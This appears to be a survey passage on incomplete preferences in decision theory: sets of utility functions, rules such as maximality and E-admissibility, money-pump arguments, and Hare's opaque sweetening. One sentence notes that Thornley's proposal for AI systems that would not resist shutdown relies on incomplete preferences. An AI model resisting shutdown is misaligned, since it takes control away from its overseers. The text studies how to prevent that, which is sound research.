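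Even a set of utility functions can't represent some preferences. Suppose a town cares about wildlife only to break ties in recreation. It prefers a plan with 5.01 for recreation and 0 for wildlife to one with 5 for recreation and 10 for wildlife, and the same holds if 5.01 is replaced by 5.001, 5.0001 and so on. Continuity would then require the town to weakly prefer a plan with 5 for recreation and 0 for wildlife to one with 5 and 10, but the town prefers the second plan. A set also can't represent the preferences of the drinker with the ten-grain threshold, because her indifference is not transitive. It can leave neighbouring cups unranked, but it can't show that she is indifferent between them.

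Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) weaken the axioms further in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*. They find that any reflexive preference that satisfies Independence has some form of expected utility representation. They then add continuity, completeness and transitivity back one at a time, and each added axiom makes the representation more specific.

### Ties at the edge of the set

Dubra and colleagues' theorem concerns weak preference. It implies that p is strictly preferred to q (p ≻ q) when no function ranks q higher and at least one ranks p higher. This is a slightly weaker condition than requiring every function to rank p higher. For example, a plan D that scores 8.7 for recreation and 1.7 for wildlife has utility 1.7 + 7w. D ties with A at w = 0.3, where both score 3.8, and beats it at every greater weight. The town therefore prefers D to A under Dubra and colleagues' condition,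 but the two plans are unranked if strict preference requires every function to rank D higher.

*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) gives a theorem for the stricter version. Its main change is to the continuity condition, which requires that if p ≻ q, then any lottery close enough to p is also preferred to q, and p is also preferred to any lottery close enough to q. With this condition, Independence and a few milder assumptions, there is a compact set of utility functions such that p ≻ q exactly when every function scores p higher, and p ~ q exactly when every function scores them equally.

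Ordinary expected utility satisfies both versions of continuity, but David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that preferences which satisfy both must be complete, unless the agent has no strict preferences at all. Anyone modeling incomplete preferences therefore has to choose between the two versions, and so decide how to treat ties at the edge of the set.

Evren chose his version so that maximising one function at a time would find everything an agent might choose. Under Dubra and colleagues' version, this method might select A even though the town prefers D, because A and D tie on the function with w = 0.3. Choices can also change abruptly. If D's wildlife score drops by any amount, however small, A and D become unranked and the town may choose A. Under Evren's version, the town may choose A with or without the drop. He acknowledges that an agent can then fail to prefer an option that is at least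 as good on every function and better on nearly all of them. For the park, this matters only when plans tie exactly at w = 0.3 or w = 0.7.

### Unsettled beliefs as well as tastes

All these theorems assume that the agent knows the probabilities. But a town may also be unsure how likely it is to grow, and then both its beliefs and its tastes can be imprecise. Nau distinguishes several ways of representing this. One is to combine every probability distribution in one set with every utility function in another. This is usually the result when people assess probabilities and utilities independently, but Nau finds no compelling axioms behind it. A more general way is to keep a set of particular pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function, as if each pair described a different adviser.

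Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave axioms for sets of probability-utility pairs. The mathematics is harder than with utilities alone, because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Suppose one council member thinks the town has a 20% chance of growing and gives some outcome a utility of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Another thinks the chance is 80% and gives the outcome 0.8. Receiving the outcome only if the town grows is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the first and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the second, or 0.34 on average. The average probability of growth is 0.5, so the averaged function values the outcome at 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68 if the town grows. The same calculation gives 0.32 if it does not. The average is not a pair because it values the outcome differently in the two cases, while each member values it the same in both.

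A set of pairs can therefore have gaps, and the argument from convex cones no longer applies directly. Seidenfeld and his co-authors used transfinite induction instead. For finitely many states and outcomes, Nau keeps the simpler geometry by first allowing utilities to depend on the state. The usual axioms without completeness then give a convex set of state-dependent utility functions. Adding the standard axiom that tastes do not depend on the state guarantees only that at least one member of this set is a genuine pair. To represent the preferences by pairs alone, Nau needs a stronger version of that axiom.

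Galaabaatar and Karni take strict preference as basic. According to Evren, their representation of strict preference over lotteries matches his, except that theirs assumes finite dimensions, and they have extended it to the setting with uncertain states. They define weak preference separately, so that it behaves like Dubra and colleagues' version. An agent can then weakly prefer D to A, but not A to D, without strictly preferring D to A. Whether she may choose A depends on which of the two relations governs her choices.

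### Which functions belong to the set

The park example starts from a formula with an unsettled weight, so it is clear which functions are in the set. Often we have only a list of comparisons. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds the set directly from such a list, without using lotteries. It starts with trades, written as formal differences, so that [A+] − [A] means giving up A and getting A+. Trades can be added together. Each weak preference makes one trade favourable, and any sum of favourable trades is also favourable. Trades that are favourable in both directions count as zero, so options the agent is indifferent between merge. Aryal calls the resulting structure the ledger group. A utility function belongs to the set exactly when it gives no favourable trade a negative value.

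For finitely many options this is just a list of linear inequalities. The five park plans give two:

u(A+) ≥ u(A) and u(B+) ≥ u(B).

A computer can easily check whether a function satisfies the inequalities, or whether every function that satisfies them ranks one plan above another. But the inequalities admit far more functions than the weights do. For example, they allow a function that scores C at 100 and everything else at 0, although C is not the best plan at any weight. The weighting formula and preferences among lotteries can each exclude that function, but rankings of plans can't. Aryal's example with two goods recovers the familiar weighted sums only because it is restricted to linear functions.

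The paper is also wrong about cycles. When strict preferences are circular (a over b, b over c, c over a), the trades around the cycle make each option reachable from the others by favourable steps, so the construction already merges the three options and treats the agent as indifferent between them. The paper claims instead that circular preferences create a special kind of inconsistency, called torsion, which a further step must remove.

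Comparisons of preference strength shrink the set further. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, model preferences that are partly ordinal and partly cardinal. An agent ranks some options, and she also ranks some exchanges of one option for another, judging for example that getting a instead of b is a bigger gain than getting c instead of d. Either ranking may be incomplete. The set contains every utility function that respects both.

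Suppose a drinker likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee. If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, the ranking alone implies only that cocoa's utility is between 0 and 1. If she adds that moving from coffee to cocoa is a bigger gain than moving from cocoa to tea, then u(cocoa) > 1 − u(cocoa), so u(cocoa) > 0.5. It follows that she prefers cocoa to a 40% chance of tea with coffee otherwise, though she has never compared the two. If the chance of tea is 60%, her statements don't determine which she prefers.

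Jansen and colleagues test whether such judgments are consistent by finding the largest margin by which a function can satisfy all the strict ones at once. The judgments are consistent if and only if this margin is positive. For the drinks, the largest margin is 1/3, reached when cocoa has utility 2/3. The analyst may also require a minimum margin, on the ground that the agent would not notice a smaller difference. A minimum of 0.1 puts cocoa between 0.55 and 0.9. A larger minimum narrows the set of functions, so the analyst has to base it on facts about the agent and not just on a wish for a clear answer.

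### Six rules for choosing

The set of utility functions represents the town's preferences, but the town still has to choose one park to build. Several rules for choosing come from the study of uncertain beliefs, where the set contains probability distributions instead of utility functions. The same arithmetic applies here because w × recreation + (1 − w) × wildlife has the form of an expected value, with w and 1 − w in the place of probabilities.

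- Interval dominance rejects an option if another option's lowest score is above its highest.
- Maximality rejects an option if some single other option scores higher at every weight.
- E-admissibility, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, rejects an option if there is no weight at which it is best or tied for best.
- Maximin picks the option with the highest minimum score.
- Minimax regret looks at how far an option falls short of the best one at each weight. This shortfall is its regret, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.
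- Hurwicz's rule gives a fixed weight β to each option's highest score and 1 − β to its lowest, and picks the option with the highest total.

| Plan | Lowest score | Highest score | Best at | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 6.2 | w ≥ 0.5 | 2.4 |
| B | 3.8 | 6.2 | w ≤ 0.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.8 | no weight | 1.4 |

Interval dominance keeps all three plans, because 4.8 lies inside the range that A and B share. Maximality also keeps all three, because A beats C only at high weights and B beats C only at low ones. E-admissibility keeps only A and B. If A+ is also available, maximality rejects A but interval dominance still keeps it. In general, every option that survives E-admissibility survives maximality, and every option that survives maximality survives interval dominance.

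Maximin picks C, whose worst-case utility is 4.8, against 3.8 for A and B. Minimax regret also picks C, whose maximum regret is 1.4, against 2.4 for A and B. Under Hurwicz's rule, A and B both get 3.8 + 2.4β and C gets 4.8, so the choice switches from C to A or B when β exceeds about 0.42.

The rules disagree about C partly because they differ on what counts as a good reason to build it. C does well under minimax regret because it is never far from the best plan. But every weight the town regards as acceptable favours some other plan, so a council member could not cite any of those weights in support of C. Evren illustrates the same pattern with an academic who must book a restaurant for a guest whose tastes he doesn't know. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian food, and a third serves both at lower quality. Maximality allows the third restaurant, but E-admissibility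 does not.

Evren also proves that if the set of functions is compact and convex, an option is best for some function exactly when it is maximal in a menu that also includes every lottery over the options. Plan C fails this test because a coin toss between A and B beats it at every weight. Someone who accepts maximality and is willing to choose by lottery is therefore committed to E-admissibility.

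Whether the set of utility functions is convex can change which options E-admissibility keeps. Suppose a new compromise scores 5.5 on both goods. The council members with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 each prefer a different plan, worth 6.2 to them, so the compromise isn't best for either. At w = 0.5, though, it beats A and B by half a point. E-admissibility keeps it if the set includes the weights in between and rejects it if the set contains only the two members' functions, although both sets represent the same preferences. Maximality keeps it in both cases.

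Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule each give a complete ranking of the options on any given menu, so they behave as if the town were indifferent where it isn't. Each rule treats A and B as tied when only those two are available, but picks A+, a small improvement on A, over B. Maximality and E-admissibility allow both A+ and B, as the town's preferences do.

Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows how widely the rules that return one winner can differ. An investor knows what four stocks will pay in each of three economic scenarios, but has no idea which scenario will occur:

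| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | Maximin |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | Minimax regret |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | Hurwicz, β = 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | Hurwicz, β = 0.5 |

Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the choice among the existing ones. If a stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 becomes available, the choice switches from stock 2 to stock 4, though nothing about either has changed. The same problem arises in the park example if a larger marsh is added with 1 for recreation and 10 for wildlife, worth 7.3 at w = 0.3 and 3.7 at w = 0.7. The largest regrets are then 3.5 for A, 2.4 for B, 2.5 for C and 2.5 for the larger marsh, so the choice moves from C to B, although B is not the best plan at any weight once the larger marsh is available.

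Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz ruled out such reversals with one of four axioms for choice under complete ignorance. The other three require that choices respect dominance and stay the same when options and states are relabelled or a duplicate state is deleted. Under some regularity conditions, the four axioms imply that only an option's best and worst results matter. Denœux takes this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. The argument is weaker for the park, because it requires scores at different weights to be comparable.

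### Rescaling one function

An agent's preferences leave the zero and unit of each utility function free. Suppose that someone subtracts 3 from every score at w = 0.3 and changes nothing at other weights. That function still ranks all plans and lotteries exactly as before, so the town's preferences are the same. Doubling every score at w = 0.3 is equally harmless. The rules respond as follows:

| Rule | Original scores | 3 subtracted at w = 0.3 | Doubled at w = 0.3 |
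|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Maximin | C | B | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |
| Hurwicz, β = 0.5 | A, B | B | B |

The results of maximality and E-admissibility never change, because these rules compare options only within one function at a time. Maximin's result changes after the subtraction because B now has the highest minimum score, at 3.2, compared with 1.8 for C and 0.8 for A. Subtraction doesn't affect minimax regret, since regret is a difference between two scores of the same function, but doubling does. It raises C's regret at w = 0.3 from 1.4 to 2.8, which is more than B's largest regret of 2.4.

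Interval dominance keeps all three plans throughout the table, but shifting the utility functions can also change its results. If each function is shifted so that A always scores 0, then A+ always scores 0.5, and interval dominance rejects A in favour of A+, which it could not do on the original scores. The same shift makes B range from −2.4 to 2.4 and C from −1.4 to 1, so maximin picks A. If the functions are shifted so that B always scores 0 instead, maximin picks B.

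These rules' recommendations therefore depend on how the functions are normalised. Minimax regret needs a common unit for all the functions, while maximin, Hurwicz's rule and interval dominance need a common zero as well. The park example is already normalised because the weights add up to 1, so a plan with 0 on both goods scores 0 at every weight, and a plan with 10 on both scores 10. Evren uses the general version of this method, which is to pick two lotteries that every function ranks in the same order and assign them 0 and 1 in each function.

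Other choices look just as natural. A planner might want to express everything in recreation points, as economists often express everything in money. That means dividing each function by its own w:

| Plan | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| B | 5.4 | 20.7 | 3.4 |
| C | 6.9 | 16.0 | 4.7 |

Now maximin picks the sports fields and minimax regret picks the marsh. In wildlife points, maximin picks the marsh and minimax regret picks the sports fields. The town's preferences are the same in all three cases, but neither rule picks C in these two.

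Jansen and colleagues scale every function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which keeps functions written with larger numbers from counting for more. If the three plans are the only outcomes, they then tie under maximin and minimax regret, because each is the worst of the three at some acceptable weight (C at w = 0.5) and so has a minimum of 0 and a largest regret of 1. Anyone who recommends C by either rule must therefore justify the scale as well as the rule. Jansen and colleagues also note that rules based on an option's lowest and highest values ignore the structure of the set. Their alternative follows E-admissibility and keeps an option if it is best under at least one compatible pair of a utility function and a probability distribution.

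### Narrowing the set by asking questions

When the agent has a definite utility function that the adviser doesn't know, the set represents the adviser's uncertainty about it. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that separate preferences the agent certainly has from those she may have. An agent necessarily prefers a to b if a is at least as good as b in every model that fits what she has said. Suppose that each option has scores on three criteria, and that the agent prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If a score that two options share never affects how they compare, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). Her stated preference doesn't determine how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2).

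The adviser can shrink the set by asking more questions. Matthias Troffaes and Ullrika Sahlin, whose work Jansen and colleagues summarise, propose measuring the utility of each attribute precisely and the weights between attributes only imprecisely, as in the park example. Craig Boutilier and his colleagues use minimax regret to decide which questions to ask. The adviser finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and recommends it if that regret is low enough. Otherwise the adviser asks a question chosen to reduce the regret, removes the utility functions that conflict with the answer, and calculates again.

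In the park example, the adviser starts with C, which can fall at most 1.4 points short of the best plan. The adviser could ask whether w is above 0.4. If the answer is no, B is best at every remaining weight. If it is yes, the weights run from 0.4 to 0.7 and the recommendation moves to A, but A could still be 1.2 points short. It is better to ask the town to choose between A and B. Either answer places w on one side of 0.5, where the chosen plan is best at every remaining weight, so the regret drops to zero without the adviser learning the exact value of w.

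The method works only if the agent can answer the adviser's questions. If the comparison itself is unsettled, the town can't answer the most useful question. The adviser is then left with C and a possible shortfall of 1.4, and that figure depends on the scale.

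## Whether it is rational to leave options unranked

A set of utility functions can describe a town that leaves plans A and B unranked, but that doesn't show that leaving them unranked is reasonable. Critics argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can end up paying for something it already had, or must reject a seemingly obvious principle about lotteries. Their arguments all rely on the pattern in the park example, where A and B stay unranked even when either one improves slightly.

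### The money pump

Suppose the town already has plan A+, and a developer offers to swap it for B. The town doesn't rank A+ against B, so the swap goes against none of its preferences, and it accepts. The developer then offers A in exchange for B. The town doesn't rank these two plans either, so it accepts again. It now has A, which is half a point worse than A+ at every weight.

The argument against the town's preferences runs as follows:

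1. The town prefers A+ to A and ranks neither of them against B.
2. Choosing either of two unranked options is rational.
3. So both swaps are rational.
4. Together, the swaps leave the town with A when it could have kept A+ for free.
5. Knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational.
6. If an agent's preferences are rational and so is each of its choices, the whole series of choices is rational too.
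7. So the town's preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson (2022) defends an argument of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* but thinks the simple version fails. The developer can't rely on this version because the town may keep B, and then the developer has only traded B for A+. In Gustafsson's terms, the pump is not forcing, because rationality permits the town to go along with the scheme but doesn't require it to.

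He also argues that a careful town would never give up A+ in the first place. Suppose the town gives up A+ and then takes A. This pair of choices is irrational, so if the town's preferences are rational, one of the choices must be a mistake. Choosing A over B can't be the mistake, because by then A+ is gone and the remaining plans are unranked, so the mistake must be giving up A+. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up A+ is a mistake even if the town would have gone on to take B.

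The resulting rule of precaution is not to give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something you don't prefer to it. This rule protects the town from the two swaps. Gustafsson then considers a version in which the town first picks one of two pairs, "A+ or B" or "A or B+", and then picks a plan from that pair. Either way, it may end up with the worse version of a plan in the other pair. The rule doesn't help here, but the developer still can't be sure of a profit.

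His final version turns precaution against the town. Suppose that the town owns A++, the twice-improved version of A, and the developer makes up to four offers:

| Offer | If the town accepts | If the town declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A+ | It hears offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A | It hears offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B+ | It hears offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets B | It keeps A++ |

The town reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it may accept or decline, because A++ and B are unranked. Declining offer 3 could therefore lead to B, which is worse than B+, but not to anything the town prefers to B+, so precaution requires the town to accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 the town is choosing between A and B+, which are unranked, so it may take A. Declining offer 1 could therefore lead to A but not to anything better than A+, so precaution requires the town to accept offer 1. It ends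 up with A+, though it could have kept A++ by declining every offer.

The town will probably never meet such a developer, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant. He holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation.

The argument also assumes that if two options stay unranked when one gets slightly worse, they also stay unranked under some slight worsening of the other. This symmetry holds in the park example. Ranges can't represent preferences with this symmetry, so an agent whose preferences fit ranges avoids the four-offer pump. Gustafsson considers a lack of symmetry irrational, arguing that whatever makes two options hard to compare should keep them unranked after a small change to either one.

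### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions are not theorems. He thinks one crucial assumption is probably false. Under that assumption, only the options still available matter to what an agent may choose, so A+ becomes irrelevant once the town has given it up. Thornley instead proposes a simple policy, under which an agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier.

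Under this policy, the town may still swap A+ for B, but it then refuses A and keeps B, which is not worse than A+. The policy also stops the four-offer pump. By offer 4 the town has turned down B+, so it will refuse B, and by offer 2 it has turned down A+, so it will refuse A. Declining offer 1 can now lead only to A++ or B+. Neither is worse than A+, and A++ is better, so the town no longer has a precautionary reason to accept offer 1.

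*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, each specifying a choice at every point the agent might reach. It sets aside the plans it finds unacceptable now, then any remaining plan that another remaining plan beat at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that is left. Petersen proves that when no chance is involved, such an agent never ends up with something worse than another plan would have given it. This holds whether the agent reconsiders its plans at every step or works backwards from the end. When chance is involved, the proof for an agent that reconsiders at every step assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for an agent that works backwards does not need this assumption.

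Gustafsson would object that the rule gives weight to a sunk cost. Imagine two towns that both hold B and have identical preferences, but only one of them once owned A+. If someone offers A, the former owner of A+ must refuse but the other town may accept, although they face the same options. This difference is odd, but the former owner loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A to B. Petersen's rule only narrows choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, as a policy of always sticking to a plan sometimes would.

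A more serious worry is that the rule turns incomplete preferences into complete ones. Petersen calls this trammelling. It matters to both Petersen and Thornley because Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that would not resist being shut down relies on incomplete preferences.

We can test the worry by asking whether a complete ranking could permit the same choices. The rule permits either option whether the town starts by choosing between A+ and B or between A and B+. A complete ranking that did the same would have to rank A+ equal to B, and A equal to B+. But then A+ ≻ A ~ B+ ≻ B, which makes A+ better than B and contradicts their being equal, so no complete ranking permits everything that the rule permits.

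Any single series of choices, however, could have come from an agent with complete preferences. The town that swaps A+ for B and then refuses A acts exactly like one with w = 0.4, for which B is worth 5.6, A+ 4.9 and A 4.4. Petersen replies that an agent's actual choices don't show which choices were permissible. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and walks towards one of them. An observer can now predict where it will end up, but its preferences haven't changed. Petersen also argues that an agent that doesn't know what choices lie ahead won't complete its preferences at all if no new options appear, and that if they do appear, the number of mutually unranked options limits how far it can complete them.

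A comment on Petersen's article objects that this redefines trammelling, and that the rule only moves trammelling to the first moment. An agent that adopts a plan for every contingency at the start behaves from then on as if it had complete preferences. This is a problem for a designer who needs the agent to stay open between particular options later. But the objection doesn't support the money pump argument, which was meant to show that leaving options unranked makes the town worse off by its own standards. The town can avoid that loss without ranking A and B in advance if it remembers what it has turned down.

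### Hare's coin toss

In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare described a problem that involves only one choice. In a version with the park plans, the town must choose between two lotteries that depend on the same fair coin:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ (2.5 + 6w) | B+ (8.5 − 6w) | 5.5 |
| Y | B (8 − 6w) | A (2 + 6w) | 5 |

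If the coin lands heads, the town gets A+ from X or B from Y. If it lands tails, the town gets B+ from X or A from Y. Neither pair is ranked, yet X is better by half a point at every weight. Philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening, because the chooser knows that X comes with a small bonus but not which plan the bonus will improve.

The usual reason for choosing X is a principle called Stochastic Dominance. Roughly, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every standard and a better chance of reaching at least one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate it with two gambles on a coin toss. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but anyone who likes money should choose the first, because it offers even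 chances of $4 and $2 rather than of $3 and $1. In the same way, X offers even chances of A+ and B+, while Y offers even chances of A and B.

Miriam Schoenfield, and separately Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, argued in 2014 that choosing Y is also permissible. One argument for this view appeals to what the town would think if it knew how the coin would land:

1. Whichever way the coin lands, the town will not prefer X's result to Y's.
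2. So the town can be certain now that it would not prefer X if it were fully informed.
3. If an agent can be certain of this, it is permissible for the agent not to prefer X now.
4. So it is permissible for the town to choose Y.

Francis and Gustafsson reject the third step, because an agent should not always adopt the attitudes that it knows it would have with more information. For example, one lottery gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. After the toss, the town will certainly prefer one result to the other, but before the toss it should be indifferent between the lotteries. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that she would prefer one of the bets to not betting if she knew how the coin would land, but she may still be right not to bet. Defenders of Y could limit the argument to cases in which the informed agent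 lacks a preference, but then they would need to explain why the agent should adopt only this attitude in advance.

Schoenfield's argument relies instead on the idea that a choice matters only for its results. Choosing X can't give the town a result it prefers to the result of Y, so there seems to be no reason to insist on X. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) finds the standard arguments for this objection to Hare's view too quick, but he also raises other problems for that view.

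Francis and Gustafsson argue that Schoenfield's idea proves too much. If states in which neither result is preferred count as neutral, then a lottery that is better in one state and unranked in the others should be better overall. Now consider three lotteries over three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

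G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and the two are unranked in the other states. In the same way, G2 is better than G3 in state 2 and G3 is better than G1 in state 3, and each pair is unranked in the other states. The town would therefore prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1, although all three lotteries offer the same plans with the same probabilities.

This cycle refutes only the stronger claim that the town must prefer the lottery that is ahead in one state. To defend Y, one need only show that the town may choose it. Doody argues that it may in cases like those in the table, but Francis and Gustafsson think that his reasons equally support preferring Y.

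They also explain why X is better by what the town cares about. On average, X provides more recreation than Y (5.5 points compared with 5) and the same amount of wildlife, so the town doesn't need to know how to weigh the two goods. Their direct argument for X combines transitivity with the Sure-Thing Principle, which allows an agent to reason separately about what happens if an event occurs and if it doesn't. They add the premise that reasoning from chances alone is appropriate at least when all options are ranked. Hare and the philosophers Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz also reject the principle that permits Y.

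Anyone who represents the town's preferences by a set of utility functions and compares lotteries by expected utility must agree that X is better. Permitting Y would mean giving up that method.

### When a lottery beats an option that none of its results beats

A set of utility functions ranks a coin toss between A and B above plan C. But once the coin has landed, the town will have either A or B, and it prefers neither of these to C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that rules out such preferences:

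Negative Dominance: if f ≻ g, then some possible result of f is preferred to some possible result of g.

If preferences were complete, the axiom would be uncontroversial, because it would imply only that g is at least as good as f when the worst result of g is at least as good as the best result of f. The axiom is also weaker than the principle that permits Y in Hare's case, because it compares results on different sides of the coin as well as on the same side. It allows the town to prefer X to Y, since X can give A+, which the town prefers to the A that Y can give.

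Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence. His example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges, so that (0, 0) is no change. The proof assumes that more of either fruit is better, and that a lottery in which only one fruit varies is worth its average:

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0). So is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
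2. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of these four results a probability of 1/4 is also as good as (0, 0).
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By Independence, the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
4. The results (0, 4) and (−4, 4) both add four oranges and average (−2, 4). The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) both add four apples and average (4, −2). By Independence, the new lottery is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2).
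5. So an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is better than (0, 0).

A consumer who ranks neither of these exchanges against no change violates Negative Dominance. This can happen even if the consumer is willing to make some comparisons between apples and oranges. With the town's weights, for example, each exchange is worth between −0.2 and 2.2, so it ranks neither above nor below no change. The conflict does not require risk neutrality, because Lederman derives it from weaker assumptions that allow the value of extra fruit to diminish.

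Since these principles can't all be kept, Lederman develops a theory that gives up Independence. Under this theory, a lottery is worth its average only when all its possible results are comparable with each other. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) meets this condition, so it is worth (1, 1) and is better than no change. An even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) has the same average but doesn't meet the condition, and it is unranked relative to no change. Lederman thinks an agent may care about which gains come with which losses, and averaging discards this information. His theory keeps Stochastic Dominance, so it still requires X in Hare's case. It would leave the coin toss between A and B unranked relative to C, which removes one argument for E-admissibility over maximality.

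Lederman proves that the theory is consistent for two goods, assuming that every exchange of one good for the other is unranked against no change. The town's preferences don't meet this condition, because its weights rank some exchanges against no change. The theory violates Independence in an unfamiliar way. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4), but a coin toss between these two lotteries is not. People often violate Independence because they value security, but Lederman doesn't see how that would explain this case. He also hasn't found a simple utility formula for the theory.

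Some sets of utility functions satisfy Negative Dominance without giving up Independence. One such set contains every function that never falls as either good increases. One of these functions assigns 1 to any plan with at least 4.8 of both goods and 0 to every other plan. It gives C a score of 1 and the toss between A and B a score of 0, so the set doesn't rank the toss above C. But the set also doesn't treat an even chance of 4 or 6 points of recreation, with wildlife fixed, as worth exactly 5 points. Lederman thinks a rational agent may value such lotteries at their averages, and the town does.

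Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. In their counterexample, a job offers a choice between two packages. The plain package pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The mystery package is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly should prefer the plain package, even if she doesn't rank it against either possible result of the mystery package. On their view, an agent who insists on an overall preference between results cares about the ranking itself and not just about money and vacation.

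The same reasoning favours the coin toss over C, because the toss provides an average of 5 points of each good, while C provides 4.8. A town that accepts this must also accept that the toss can be better than C even though the town will not prefer either outcome of the toss to C. That is awkward, but rejecting it means ignoring an average gain in both of the things the town cares about.

### A conflict that involves two people

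Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue that preferences about what is good should be complete. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and that a fair coin decides the careers of two people:

| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Artist | Banker |
| 1 | Second | Banker | Artist |
| 2 | First | Slightly better artist's life | Banker |
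| 2 | Second | Artist | Banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are unranked, each result of lottery 2 should be unranked with each result of lottery 1, and a sufficiently small improvement for one of the artists doesn't change this. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better than lottery 1.

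But lottery 2 is better for the first person, who has the same chance of a banker's life and a chance of a slightly better artist's life, and it is equally good for the second person. It is therefore better under the principle Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, by which one lottery is better than another if everyone has the same chance of existing in both and it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. If the lives are unranked, the two principles contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both must deny that the lives are unranked.

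Suppose two towns with the same unsettled weight w each get a park, with A for the artist's life and B for the banker's. The total utility of lottery 1 is 10 whichever way the coin lands. Lottery 2 gives 4.5 + 12w on heads and 16 − 12w on tails. Each of these totals is above 10 at some weights and below 10 at others. Lottery 2's expected total is 10.25 at every weight, so this set of utility functions satisfies Personal Good and violates Negative Dominance.

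Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument beyond careers. Suppose that adding a person with a certain kind of life makes a population neither better nor worse than it was, nor equally good. The same conflict then arises when non-existence replaces being a banker. It also arises when two groups replace the two people, so the argument also applies to theories that don't settle how to compare, say, total welfare with equality.

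Tarsney and colleagues consider giving up either Personal Good or Negative Dominance. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good, because it can favour a lottery that is certain to leave people unequal. The two principles can also conflict when everything is ranked, if there are infinitely many possible results and no limit on the number of people. In their example, one lottery gives everyone who might exist a 2/3 chance of a good life if they exist, but is certain to produce one more bad life than good lives. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives. Everyone has better prospects in the first lottery, but the second is certain to have the better total, so at least one of the principles must fail in some cases.

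Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for someone who wants to keep incomplete preferences is to give up Negative Dominance, especially if being unranked means that several complete rankings disagree. People who permit Y in Hare's case can't do this, because the principle that permits Y implies Negative Dominance. They have to reject Personal Good or accept that the two lives can be ranked.

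## Probability distributions over utilities

A set of utility functions treats all its members alike. If some seem more likely than others, we can assign each a probability, which gives a distribution over utilities. For example, the town might consider all values of its recreation weight, w, from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, or it might think w is probably close to 0.5.

The probabilities in a probability distribution over utilities can describe how often people make each choice, when choices vary between occasions or between people. They can also express someone's uncertainty about a single utility function that is already settled. It is easy to write down a distribution without deciding which of these the probabilities measure, but averaging the utilities is natural only if they express uncertainty. Most of the difficulties in this area come from the averaging.

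### Choices that vary

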